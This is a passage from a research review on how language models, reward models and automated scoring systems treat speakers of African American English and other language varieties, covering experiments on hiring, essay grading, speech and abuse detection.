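A model could disadvantage AAE writers for two reasons. It might have difficulty processing AAE, and so misread a message or do a worse job of what the writer asked. Or it might understand the message and still predict that the writer is lazy. Peters calls the counterparts of these problems in human readers disfluency bias and stereotype bias. If a model has difficulty with AAE, it should be worse at predicting AAE text and solving problems written in it. If it stereotypes AAE writers, that should show up in what it predicts about them, including traits unrelated to how easy they are to understand.

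*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) mostly investigates how much difficulty models have with AAE. Yang gave eight models about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each in an SAE and an AAE version. Every model solved fewer of the AAE versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points depending on the model and on whether it could reason step by step before answering. When GPT-5.5 reasoned first, it solved 91.1 percent of the SAE problems and 88.0 percent of the AAE ones. Yang then looked for differences between the two varieties at each stage of processing, from splitting the text to producing the final answer.

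#### Splitting the text

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common word such as *building* may be a single token, while *buildin* may be split into several. AAE tweets averaged about seven more tokens per hundred words than their SAE versions, which can make AAE slightly slower and more expensive to process.

The extra tokens do not seem to explain why AAE is harder for models to predict. Yang also tested texts that a program had converted into Indian and Singaporean English. These needed fewer tokens than the SAE originals but were harder to predict than the AAE conversions.

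A second test also suggests that the way models split text doesn't cause the accuracy gap. Yang made nine models read the problems one character at a time, so that *buildin* and *building* were both just strings of letters. If the splitting caused the gap, this should have closed it. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. However, all nine had learned from text split in the usual way, so the test shows only that changing how a finished model reads doesn't help. It doesn't show whether a model that had read characters from the start would have the same gap.

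#### Predicting and learning

Yang next measured how well nine models predicted the problems before any post-training. All nine predicted the AAE versions less well than the SAE versions. The average gap was 0.56 on a logarithmic scale, so in the AAE versions the models typically gave the actual next token about 57 percent as much probability as in the SAE versions.

Yang also examined what the models would learn from each version. In training, a program calculates a gradient, the set of adjustments to a model's internal numbers that would make it predict a given text slightly better. Two gradients that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1, and two with nothing in common have a similarity of 0. Gradients for two unrelated SAE problems had an average similarity of 0.57, but the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem averaged only 0.35. Randomly deleting 15 percent of the characters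 in an SAE problem had almost the same effect, with a similarity of 0.36.

A gradient depends on a text's wording as well as its content, so Yang reads too much into the measure in concluding that models have more difficulty learning from AAE versions of a text than from unrelated SAE texts. A model can learn to predict AAE from an AAE text but not from an SAE text, so the two should produce somewhat different adjustments. The similarity between the gradients was also nearly the same whether or not a model solved both versions of a problem, so it doesn't help explain which AAE problems models get wrong.

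AAE lowered accuracy on the problems by 3.1 percentage points, whereas random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. Yet deleting 15 percent of the characters made the problems harder to predict than putting them into AAE did, so unpredictability can't be the only cause of the accuracy gap. A model may predict that an AAE text will continue with weaker reasoning, and so produce weaker reasoning itself. In that case a stereotype would be affecting its answer to a maths problem. The AAE versions may also have been more ambiguous in some cases. Yang's experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

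#### Reading the dialect from inside

As a model processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. Yang took these numbers from the point where each of nine models was about to answer, and trained a simple classifier to tell from them whether the problem was in AAE or SAE. The classifier was right at least 99 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent by chance, and at least 86 percent of the time when the models read single characters.

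This isn't bias in itself, since a model has to recognise AAE to understand habitual *be*. But it shows that information about the writer's dialect is still available when the model gives its answer, even if it is irrelevant to the question. A stereotype could therefore affect the answer without any mention of dialect in the prompt.

Yang argues that the disadvantage builds up at every stage. The experiments support the weaker claim that a difference is measurable at every stage. Yang did not train any models and acknowledges that the study cannot identify when the differences arose. Finding that out would require training otherwise identical models on, for example, different amounts of AAE.

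### Do reward models make it worse?

Post-training could in principle correct bias a model learned from its original text. Whether it does depends largely on the reward model, which scores the answers and so determines what the main model learns to produce.

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used fixed rules of grammar and spelling to convert all the texts into AAE. Every reward model picked the better answer less often on the AAE versions, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In one example, a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal higher in SAE but scored an answer that supplied a number higher in AAE.

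All 17 reward models also gave the converted AAE answers lower scores than the SAE originals. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, some models scored SAE higher, slightly more models scored AAE higher, and many had no strong preference. The lower scores for the converted answers may partly reflect clumsy conversions. In an earlier study, AAE speakers rated texts produced by the spelling rules only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs were also an imperfect test, because they were mostly tweets with no prompt before them, and reward models normally score answers to prompts.

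Yang's results for ten other reward models are similarly mixed. Each model scored the same correct answer after an SAE and an AAE version of the problem, and eight gave significantly different scores. On average, scores were higher after the SAE version for programming problems and after the AAE version for logic and planning problems, but all the differences were small. Yang also had the models score single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the AAE texts, such as *lil*, scored higher than tokens found only in the SAE texts, such as *Calculate*. This is weak evidence about dialect, since *Calculate* would be a strange answer in any variety.

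Reward models thus seem to score AAE less reliably, but not consistently lower. When the prompt was in AAE, however, all 17 models that Mire and colleagues tested gave higher scores to answers in SAE than to answers in AAE.

None of this shows that reward models encode a low opinion of people who write AAE, because the models score answers, and most answers contain no opinion of the user. The lack of such opinions may also explain why human feedback barely changed the stereotypes that Hofmann and colleagues measured. A human rater can mark down an answer that insults Black people, but will rarely see what the model would predict about someone who writes *she don't mind*.

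### Rating tweets alone and in pairs

Evidence of stereotypes has to come from judgements about traits. Kondapally and colleagues collected such judgements by having three models rate paired tweets on twelve traits, which formed six opposing pairs such as determination and laziness. The models rated each tweet either alone or side by side with its counterpart, and either with or without a label naming its language variety. The models answered each prompt five times, and the researchers used the most common rating.

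When the models rated unlabelled tweets one at a time, most of the effects were small or medium. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had effect sizes below 0.5 for nine of the twelve traits. The gaps generally grew when the models rated tweets side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, effect sizes rose by an average of 52 percent, and the number of traits with an effect above 0.5 went from eight to eleven. The table gives the average side-by-side ratings for six of the traits, with SAE first and AAE second.

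| Trait | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3 | Small OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.84 / 3.03 | 3.31 / 1.83 | 3.51 / 2.87 |
| Unsophistication | 2.03 / 3.29 | 2.70 / 4.11 | 2.57 / 3.23 |
| Intelligence | 3.01 / 2.61 | 2.89 / 2.30 | 3.13 / 2.82 |
| Stupidity | 1.17 / 1.86 | 1.96 / 2.81 | 1.69 / 2.08 |
| Laziness | 1.43 / 1.72 | 2.12 / 3.02 | 1.76 / 2.14 |
| Determination | 3.01 / 2.79 | 3.03 / 3.00 | 3.48 / 3.20 |

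A model that has trouble processing AAE might well rate it as less articulate, which could explain some of these gaps. The laziness ratings are much harder to explain that way, because being hard to follow doesn't make someone lazy. DeepSeek-V3 rated the AAE tweets almost a full point higher for laziness but gave both versions practically the same score for determination, so it did not rate the AAE tweets worse on every trait. Laziness is also one of the oldest American stereotypes about Black people.

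Some of the gap may still come from differences other than dialect. In one published pair, the model gave both versions 3 for intelligence, but it gave the SAE version 2 for incoherence and the AAE version 5. The AAE tweet had almost no punctuation and ended with "nite nite", while the SAE version had full stops and standard spelling, neither of which is a feature of dialect.

Kondapally and colleagues argue that the side-by-side ratings are closer to real decisions, such as ranking job applicants. They are partly right, because ranking requires comparison. But two applicants don't normally write the same thing, and when the content is identical, the language variety is almost the only difference the model can respond to. Two other versions of Llama also did not consistently show the increase.

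The researchers also calculated a counterfactual gap, the average size of the difference between the two ratings in a pair, regardless of which was higher. This catches cases where a model favours AAE in one pair and SAE in the next, which cancel out in an ordinary average. But it also counts random variation as bias, and Llama's ratings often changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Measuring the average gap between two ratings of the same tweet would help show how much of the counterfactual gap is random.

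### Naming a dialect and naming a race

The labels in this experiment were statements such as "This is a tweet written in AAVE" (another abbreviation for AAE). When models rated tweets one at a time, the labels made little difference overall, and the bias was slightly weaker with them in two of the three models. When models rated tweets side by side, the labels widened the gaps in DeepSeek-V3 and the small OpenAI model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the favourable overt results of the 2024 experiments.

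The two results are compatible, because the overt 2024 prompts named a race, while the label "AAVE" names a way of writing. Models learn from text in which discussions of non-standard dialects often involve correctness and education, so the label may strengthen only those associations. The overt prompts also contained no AAE, but the labelled tweets kept all their dialect features. A direct test would attach three labels to the same tweets: one naming the writer's race, one naming the dialect, and one naming neither.

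*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) suggests why caution about race might not extend to indirect cues. The researchers found that when the context is ambiguous, post-trained models, unlike models without that training, fail to represent race early in processing. They think this keeps the models' safeguards from activating. When they made the models represent race more strongly, implicit bias decreased. Their experiments used word associations, not texts in AAE, so applying the explanation to dialect is a guess. It also can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Haiku connected AAE with Black names and still described AAE writers more negatively.

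### Changing the model

In the earliest remedy, Bolukbasi and colleagues identified a direction in their embedding that corresponded to gender and removed it from words that should be neutral. *Nurse* was then equally far from *he* and *she*, while *queen* remained female. This required pairs of words whose definitions differ mainly in gender, and a list of words that ought to be neutral. Such lists are hard to draw up for dialect, because the social meaning of *be* or *don't* depends on the sentence around it. The method also leaves the training articles unchanged, so a new embedding trained on them would learn the stereotypes again.

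Activation steering, a more recent relative of this approach, shifts a model's internal numbers while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports that steering makes models continue AAE texts in AAE more often than prompting or fine-tuning does. This result doesn't show whether steering changes how models judge people.

Developers could also train models on more AAE, especially ordinary writing by AAE speakers. That should reduce the models' difficulty with AAE. It would probably do less to reduce stereotypes, because the larger models that Hofmann and colleagues tested predicted AAE better but showed stronger stereotypes about its speakers. The training text would also still include what other people have written about those speakers.

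#### Training a model to give equal scores

Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the stereotypes directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, which means giving a finished model some further training on a narrow task. They took the model's own ratings of the SAE tweets, when it had rated them alone, and trained it to give the same ratings to both versions of each tweet. They used 80 percent of the pairs for training and kept the rest for checking and testing. (Whether equal scores are the right goal is a separate question, which depends on what the scores are for.)

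When the fine-tuned model rated tweets one at a time, the effect size fell for about half the traits. The paper is inconsistent about which ones. Its introduction lists intelligence and articulateness among the improvements, but its results section reports that the gaps for both grew. It is clearer about the side-by-side ratings, where the gaps shrank for four traits (determination, sophistication, rudeness and aggression) and grew for the other eight.

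One likely reason is that training only showed the model one tweet at a time. The model could learn to give a tweet a different score while keeping the association that had produced the old one, and that association could affect its judgments again when it compared tweets. The researchers warn that equalising scores may leave the source of the bias in place. A company that checked its fine-tuned model only on single texts could conclude that it had fixed the problem, and then use the model to rank applicants.

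Refusals make the comparison between the model before and after fine-tuning less certain. Before fine-tuning, Llama refused to rate 42 percent of the AAE tweets and 39 percent of the SAE tweets when given each one alone, often saying that it shouldn't profile people. Afterwards, it refused about 5 and 3 percent, respectively. The researchers excluded refusals from the results, so the later averages probably include many tweets that the earlier ones left out. Fine-tuning also made the model much more likely to judge people by their tweets, which isn't clearly an improvement.

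### Changing the instructions

Most organisations that use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change its instructions. Kondapally and colleagues added two sentences to their prompt, telling the model that the same meaning can be expressed in different dialects and that it should not let dialect influence its evaluation. This reduced the gaps for some traits, sometimes by more than fine-tuning did, but the results varied too much between runs to be dependable.

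Ullasci and colleagues compared three remedies in their study of 15 sentence pairs:

- a role prompt, which told the model that it was an unbiased linguistic analyst and should consider only the content;
- a step-by-step prompt, which told it to check whether its judgement rested on what the person said or on how they said it;
- a sequence in which one model wrote an answer, a second criticised any unsupported assumptions in it, and a third revised it.

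They used the same eight tasks as before, such as choosing adjectives, a job or a name for the writer. Another language model then scored each answer for bias from 1 to 10. The table shows how much higher answers about AAE writers scored, on average, than answers about SAE writers.

| Model | No remedy | Role prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Critic and reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
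| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

Both prompts helped Claude Haiku a great deal. With the role prompt, it stopped calling AAE writers lazy, dirty or stupid, and it chose software engineer over janitor for six of them instead of one. With the step-by-step prompt, it began to refuse some tasks, such as guessing the writer's name. For many uses, refusing is the best answer, because there is no good reason to guess someone's name from their grammar.

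The same prompts made Llama 3.2 more biased. Without a remedy, it trusted 11 of the 15 SAE writers and 7 of the AAE writers with an important task. With the step-by-step prompt, it trusted 14 SAE writers and only 2 AAE writers. Telling a model to watch for the influence of dialect also draws its attention to dialect, which may have had the same effect as the labels in side-by-side ratings. An employer who added a fairness instruction without testing it could therefore increase the bias.

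The critic and reviser produced the smallest gap in all three models, but the evidence is weak. Each average is based on only 120 answers, and the individual scores varied widely, so chance could explain the difference between 0.38 and 0.68. The judge was also a language model and may share the biases it was used to measure. Ullasci and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and plan to use human judges in future.

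Instructions and critics also leave the model unchanged. Its associations between AAE and particular traits remain, and they can affect its output again when someone rewords the prompt or removes the critic to save money. A critic can also only catch bias that is visible in the output. It can object to the word *lazy* in a written profile, but if the software only produces a score of 3 out of 5, there may be no sign that dialect affected it.

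## How do automated scores in hiring, education and language tests treat different speakers?

Automated scores differ between groups of speakers in some experiments, but the size and direction of the difference depend on what the researchers varied. Models have scored Indian interviewees lower than British ones, and hesitant answers lower than confident ones. Recent hiring models mostly treat Black and white names alike or slightly favour the Black ones. Scoring systems for a French language exam showed almost no differences between groups of candidates. Few of these results come from software that was being used to make decisions about real people.

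### Interview answers

In an automated first interview, a candidate records answers to set questions, software transcribes them, and a model returns ratings or a recommendation. A low rating can end the application before anyone at the company has looked at it. Having a person make the final choice may not help much. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people picked candidates with advice from a simulated model and mirrored its bias.

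In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland, each answering five general interview questions. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities and employers with placeholders such as "Person X". GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 then acted as recruiters and rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling.

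Both models rated the 99 usable Indian transcripts lower than the 95 UK ones on hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median ratings on these measures ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK group. Only GPT-4o showed a significant gap on self-promotion. After the researchers adjusted for sentence length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and the use of hesitant or assertive words, UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling.

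The models may prefer Western ways of speaking, as Rao and colleagues infer from the gap in scores, but the two groups differed in too many other ways for the study to show it. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' own university, whereas half of the UK participants were 30 or older. Older candidates have more work experience to tell stories about, and the gap was largest in storytelling. The UK participants also all spoke English as their first language, so the study can't separate a reaction to Indian English from a reaction to second-language English. It also has no independent measure of how good the answers were. Transcription errors could have lowered the Indian scores too, although a manual check of 30 percent of the transcripts found that most errors were in names and places, which the researchers had removed.

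A second test in the same study changed only the candidate's name. The researchers gave each of 50 Indian transcripts eight names, which signalled gender, region (North or South India) and caste (upper or lower). Region and caste made no significant difference to GPT-4o's ratings, and small gender differences did not hold up in follow-up comparisons. But all the names were Indian, so the test can't show whether an Indian candidate would score higher under a British name.

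#### The cost of "I think"

Hedging is language that softens a claim, such as "I think", "perhaps" or "sort of". In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues tested how hedging affects models' ratings of interview answers when the content stays the same. They prepared a good answer to each of 100 interview questions, had GPT-4o produce a hedged version, and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. Seven models then scored ten-question interviews on a five-point scale and decided whether the candidate should advance. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each version.

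Hedged answers averaged 2.61, about 20 percent below the 3.28 average for confident ones. (The paper's abstract gives 25.6 percent, apparently because it divides the difference by the lower score.) All seven models scored the hedged answers lower, and they more often advised against advancing the candidate or expressed reservations. In their written reasons, the models listed missing detail as a fault in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 confident ones. A rejected candidate reading this feedback would probably try to fix the content of their answers instead of the style.

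Whether the lower scores are biased depends on what an employer can infer from hedging. Someone who says "I think the server is overloaded" claims less than someone who says "the server is overloaded", and an employer might reasonably care about the difference. But many people hedge out of politeness, and a candidate who admits real uncertainty may be a better hire than one who hides it.

Kharchenko and colleagues call the lower ratings for hedged answers a bias partly because women hedge more than men, citing 22.1 hedges per thousand words for women in job interviews and 20.3 for men. That difference is much smaller than the one between an answer with added hedges and one without any, so the 20 percent drop is a poor measure of how much women lose on average. The effect may also be smaller in practice. In the interview transcripts from India and the UK, where people hedged as much as they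 normally would, the amount of hedging had no significant relation to any of the four ratings.

### What audits of names can show

A model that screens CVs usually receives a CV and a job description, and returns a score or a yes-or-no answer. The applicants it ranks highest go on to a recruiter. Auditors have mostly tested such models by changing the name on the CV, as economists did earlier when they sent fictitious applications to employers.

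Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of candidate profiles for real entry-level jobs in the US. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted profiles with white names 2.1 percentage points more often. An earlier field experiment with large American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Most of the later models also favoured women over men.

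Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first reversed the old preference and has since moved models towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-4o-mini from 2024 slightly favoured Black names and GPT-5.4-mini from 2026 favoured neither group. But the evidence for the starting point comes from a single model, and several models from 2025 and 2026 still favoured Black names.

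In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest models in this literature, on 572 real CVs from 11 occupations. They added one line to each CV, either a name or a statement of the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin. Neither model's average scores or rankings changed significantly for any group.

Running the same model again on the same CVs, however, often changed which candidates ranked highest. On average, 30 percent of the candidates in GPT-6 Luna's usual top five dropped out of it in any single run, compared with 18 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol. This much random variation can hide a small bias, and it means that some applicants miss the shortlist by luck. The scores also weren't very informative. When Ul Haq and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna on a separate set of CVs labelled for suitability, it scored a suitable CV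 higher than an unsuitable one only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

#### Names and the wording of summaries

Some employers have a model summarise each CV for a recruiter or another model to read. A name could affect the decision through the summary's wording even if the summary leaves the name out. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,073 artificial CVs, based on standard descriptions of the work in each job. GPT-4o-mini and three open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, wrote nearly a million summaries of them. Between versions of the same CV, only the applicant's name changed, to suggest one of eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three sentences of facts and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job.

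The factual sentences, length and positivity of the summaries stayed largely the same whatever the name. The fourth sentence usually changed little, but occasionally it changed a lot, especially in the open models. In one example, Llama assessed the same applicant for a chief executive job under two names. It credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, and with experience in "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's name. The second wording makes the applicant sound more experienced in management.

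Two models then scored how well each applicant fitted the job, from 1 to 10, based on the original CV, only the fourth sentence of the summary, or the whole summary. The table shows the percentage of all pairs of names on the same CV in which one name scored 6 or higher and the other scored lower. The summaries are the ones Gemma wrote.

| Model giving the score | Original CV | Fourth sentence only | Whole summary |
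|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.6 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemma | 2.9 | 10.2 | 4.4 |

When the models scored the original CVs, some racial groups consistently did better than others. When the models were given only the fourth sentence, the differences between groups became negligible. However, changing the name altered the outcome for individual applicants more often, which an audit comparing only group averages would miss.

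Much of the variation seems to have little to do with race or gender. In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where changing the name made an unusually large difference to the fourth sentence of the summary, the wording also varied unusually widely when the model summarised the same CV twice under the same name. Nghiem and colleagues therefore suggest running each summary twice and having a person review those that change a lot, which requires no information about the applicant's group.

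#### Why a clean result on names is not enough

None of these audits varied how the candidates wrote. Gao and colleagues' profiles listed schools, grades and jobs, with no prose by the applicant, and the other two studies kept the text of each CV fixed. Such audits can find that a model treats names equally, but they don't test how it would treat a cover letter in AAE. The models Törnberg tested slightly favoured Black names but marked down AAE.

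### Essays and language exams

An essay-scoring system gives a text a mark or a level, which can determine whether someone graduates, enters a university or, in some language tests, qualifies to immigrate. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) traces high-stakes systems back to e-rater, which its developers built for the GMAT, a business school admission test, and described in 1998. Early systems measured features of the text that their designers had chosen, while later ones learned directly from essays that people had marked. The TOEFL, a test of English, and the GRE, a graduate admission test, have used automated scores together with human ones, but the Pearson Test of English has used a system without human raters.

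Researchers have mostly evaluated these systems by how closely their marks agree with human ones, often on a single collection of English essays. But a system can agree well with human raters overall and still mark a small group too low. High agreement also doesn't rule out bias if the human raters were prejudiced, because the system learns from their marks.

Teachers can now ask a general-purpose chatbot to grade essays without training a system on marked examples. In an early test cited by Wilkens and colleagues, GPT-3 matched the reference mark on 52 percent of essays. Törnberg's trait ratings and the reward-model tests by Mire and colleagues give some reason to worry about how chatbots would grade students who write in AAE, but neither study used student essays or a marking scheme. To measure the effect on grades, researchers would need to give a model the same essays in AAE and standard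 English and ask for separate marks for argument and grammar. A lower mark for the same argument would be much harder to defend than a lower mark for grammar, which might follow from the assignment.

#### The French exam

Of the scoring studies discussed here, the French study checked group differences most thoroughly. It used essays from the *Test de connaissance du français*, an exam people take for purposes such as French citizenship, French residence or immigration to Canada. Wilkens and colleagues built eight versions of a scoring system around CamemBERT, a French language model that analyses text but doesn't write it. Each version assigned an essay one of six levels, from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most proficient.

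Researchers trained and tested the systems on 27,683 essays, each marked by at least two people. They then tested the systems on another 961 essays, for which 9 to 55 people had determined the correct level. The best system gave exactly the right level to 67 percent of these. Two raters picked at random from the pool got 59 and 65 percent right. When the system was wrong, it was almost always off by one level.

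The researchers checked whether the systems' errors varied with candidates' gender, the writing task, or the language candidates mostly used in daily life. They found no bias in either set as a whole, but they did find some among 791 essays in the larger set whose two human raters had disagreed by two levels. For one of the eight systems, the candidate's language accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in the size of the errors on these essays. Some of this could be chance, because there were so few essays from speakers of so many languages. It still matters that the problem appeared in the essays that human raters also found hardest to score.

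This is good evidence that an automated score need not disadvantage candidates because of their first language. But the study counted a score as biased if it departed from the human scores more for one group than another (one of several possible definitions), so it would not detect any prejudice that the systems shared with the raters. It also didn't compare varieties of French, such as those of Quebec and West Africa. A candidate who grew up speaking French in Dakar might have different problems with the exam from someone who learned it in Moscow.

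Unlike a job interview, a language exam is supposed to measure the quality of the candidate's language, so it should mark down grammatical errors. But an automated system can still give one kind of error too much weight. Wilkens and colleagues found that their best system relied heavily on spelling. It placed some essays at A1 that human raters had put two levels higher, at B1, for their fluency and sentence structure. One candidate had written *mont sanc* for *mon sac* ("my bag"). Another had consistently typed *è* in place of *e*, which a French reader can easily follow but the system could not handle. The researchers suggest a keyboard problem or an undiagnosed eye condition as possible causes. Average scores for each language group would not reveal scoring mistakes like these.

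### A comparison with speech

Speech is often converted to text before a model scores it. According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), some companies transcribe interview answers and score them for clarity, keywords or sentiment, and schools use similar technology for reading tests. The article reports that major transcription systems make far more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. A candidate can therefore lose marks for words that the software transcribed incorrectly.

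Newer models can take in speech directly. *The Cost of Sounding Different*, a University of Washington study presented at the EMNLP conference in 2026, found that such models transcribed speakers accurately but still described some of them as hard to understand and gave them lower scores for identical content. Since the models recognised the words, they may instead have learned that people often call these speakers' accents hard to understand. The finding is relevant to whether models struggle with AAE or stereotype its writers, because it shows that a model can process someone's language successfully and still mark the person down for it. If an employer asked such a model to score candidates for clarity, the scores would reflect a prejudice about accents.

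Other speech studies from 2026 found smaller or less consistent effects:

- *VIBE* (2026) compared models' responses to different accents across several tasks. On one set of recordings, the average disparity was 8.25 when models gave advice but only 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. That is reassuring about hiring, though the recordings came from only 24 speakers.
- In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), the models were about equally polite to everyone, and 88 percent of comparisons of respectfulness ended in a tie. The helpfulness of their advice varied more. One model's average helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for Southern British speakers than for Eastern European ones, while in another model the largest gap between accents was 0.14.
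- *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions and found them relatively robust to the speaker's demographic characteristics. Voxtral, for example, answered between 79 and 81 percent of questions correctly for American, British and Indian voices. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered its accuracy by as much as 5 points, more than any difference between accents.

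These results don't contradict the Washington study, because they mostly measure something else. A model can answer an Indian speaker's question correctly and still give that speaker a low score for communication. So testing whether a model serves all speakers equally well can't replace testing how it evaluates them.

As with the landlords in Oakland and Woodside, a result from one social setting may not hold in another, and the bias may even change direction. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) adapted Rubin's 1992 experiment by pairing the same native-speaker recordings with different faces. In Korean, the models rated speakers as more competent when a face accompanied the voice, and the increase was largest for white and Black faces. In English-speaking settings, most of the commercial models showed the opposite pattern.

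### From experiments to systems in use

The best data on a deployed hiring tool come from pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for many employers. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records of 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each position, a model compared an applicant's play with that of people already in the job and returned "recommend" or "do not recommend". Employers were unlikely to consider applicants who were not recommended.

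Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. That is within the usual American guideline, which calls for a closer look when one group's rate falls below four fifths of the highest group's. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found that about 11 percent of those they could test fell short of the guideline for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions. In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers explain that if a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, the two can cancel out in the overall figures. They estimate that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have gone forward if the tool had recommended everyone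 at the rate of the most favoured group.

When many employers use the same supplier, its tool can reject the same person repeatedly. Among people in the records who applied for ten positions, the tool rejected 4 percent for all ten, more than would be expected if each decision were independent.

Pymetrics scored games, so its records show racial disparities in a deployed tool but are not evidence about language. The evidence that language itself changes a score comes from experiments. It is strong for hedging and AAE, because researchers kept the content the same or nearly the same, but weak for Indian English, where the content varied. The French results fall between deployment records and experiments, because researchers ran their systems on real candidates' essays that human raters had already marked. The organisation that runs the exam has since started using an automated scoring engine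 alongside its human raters, whom it keeps partly because they can spot problems the software misses, such as off-topic essays.

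## What goes wrong when machines check writing for abuse, AI authorship or a person's origin?

Some software may flag a post as abusive, an essay as machine-written, or an asylum seeker's stated origin as doubtful. A false positive amounts to accusing someone who has done nothing wrong. Abuse classifiers have wrongly flagged AAE far more often than the English of white Americans, and moderation systems still often mishandle slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. In a well-known 2023 test, AI detectors wrongly flagged most essays by second-language users, though the best detectors now make far fewer such errors. The accuracy of dialect recognition in asylum cases is hard to judge because the German authorities have published little about it beyond overall success rates.

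### How AAE came to look offensive

An abuse classifier usually learns from thousands of posts that people have labelled offensive or harmless, picking up which words and phrases go with each label. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by paid online workers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They used a program to estimate, from each tweet's vocabulary, how likely it was to be in African American English. Tweets with higher estimates were more often labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

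The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. Among tweets that the workers had not labeled offensive, the first classifier labeled 46.3 percent of those in AAE offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in the English typical of white users. Among tweets not labeled abusive, the second labeled 26.0 percent of those in AAE abusive, compared with 4.5 percent of those in white users' English. It also cleared 30.5 percent of the problem tweets (including spam) in white users' English, but only 4.2 percent of those in AAE.

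Since these error rates take the workers' labels as correct, the classifiers were harsher on AAE than the workers had been. This may be partly because of how the smaller collection was built. Its creators searched Twitter for terms from a database of hate speech, and the workers labelled 77 percent of the results offensive, so the classifier may have been trained on very few harmless tweets in AAE. But Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

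Sap and colleagues also tested whether information about a tweet's dialect or its writer's likely race would change how people labeled it, using new workers and 1,351 tweets. With no extra information, workers said a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5 percent of cases. This fell to 33.1 percent when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1 percent when workers had to consider the writer's likely race. The workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the experiment shows that the same words can get a different label depending on who people think wrote them.

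Labels also depend on the annotators' beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE posts as toxic. Their own race made no difference to these ratings, so recruiting more diverse annotators may not fix the labels.

### Moderation by language models

Platforms are now replacing these classifiers with language models, which can apply a moderation policy written in ordinary English. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, an older classifier that is still available, on 10,000 AAE and 10,000 SAE tweets. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 for the AAE tweets and 0.15 for the SAE tweets. The tweets weren't matched for content, so some of the gap may come from what people wrote about or how much they swore. Ghimire also points out that a score has no consequences until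 someone chooses the threshold above which a post is flagged. At almost every threshold, the classifier flagged more AAE tweets than SAE tweets.

Newer models show a smaller gap in the same direction when the messages have the same content. In Törnberg's experiment, 18 of 19 language models were more likely to call a message toxic when it was written in AAE than in SAE, by 9 percentage points on average. All the messages were annoyed or confrontational, so the experiment didn't measure how often the models would flag a friendly one. But *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini failed to recognise joy about four times as often in tweets with many AAE features as in other tweets.

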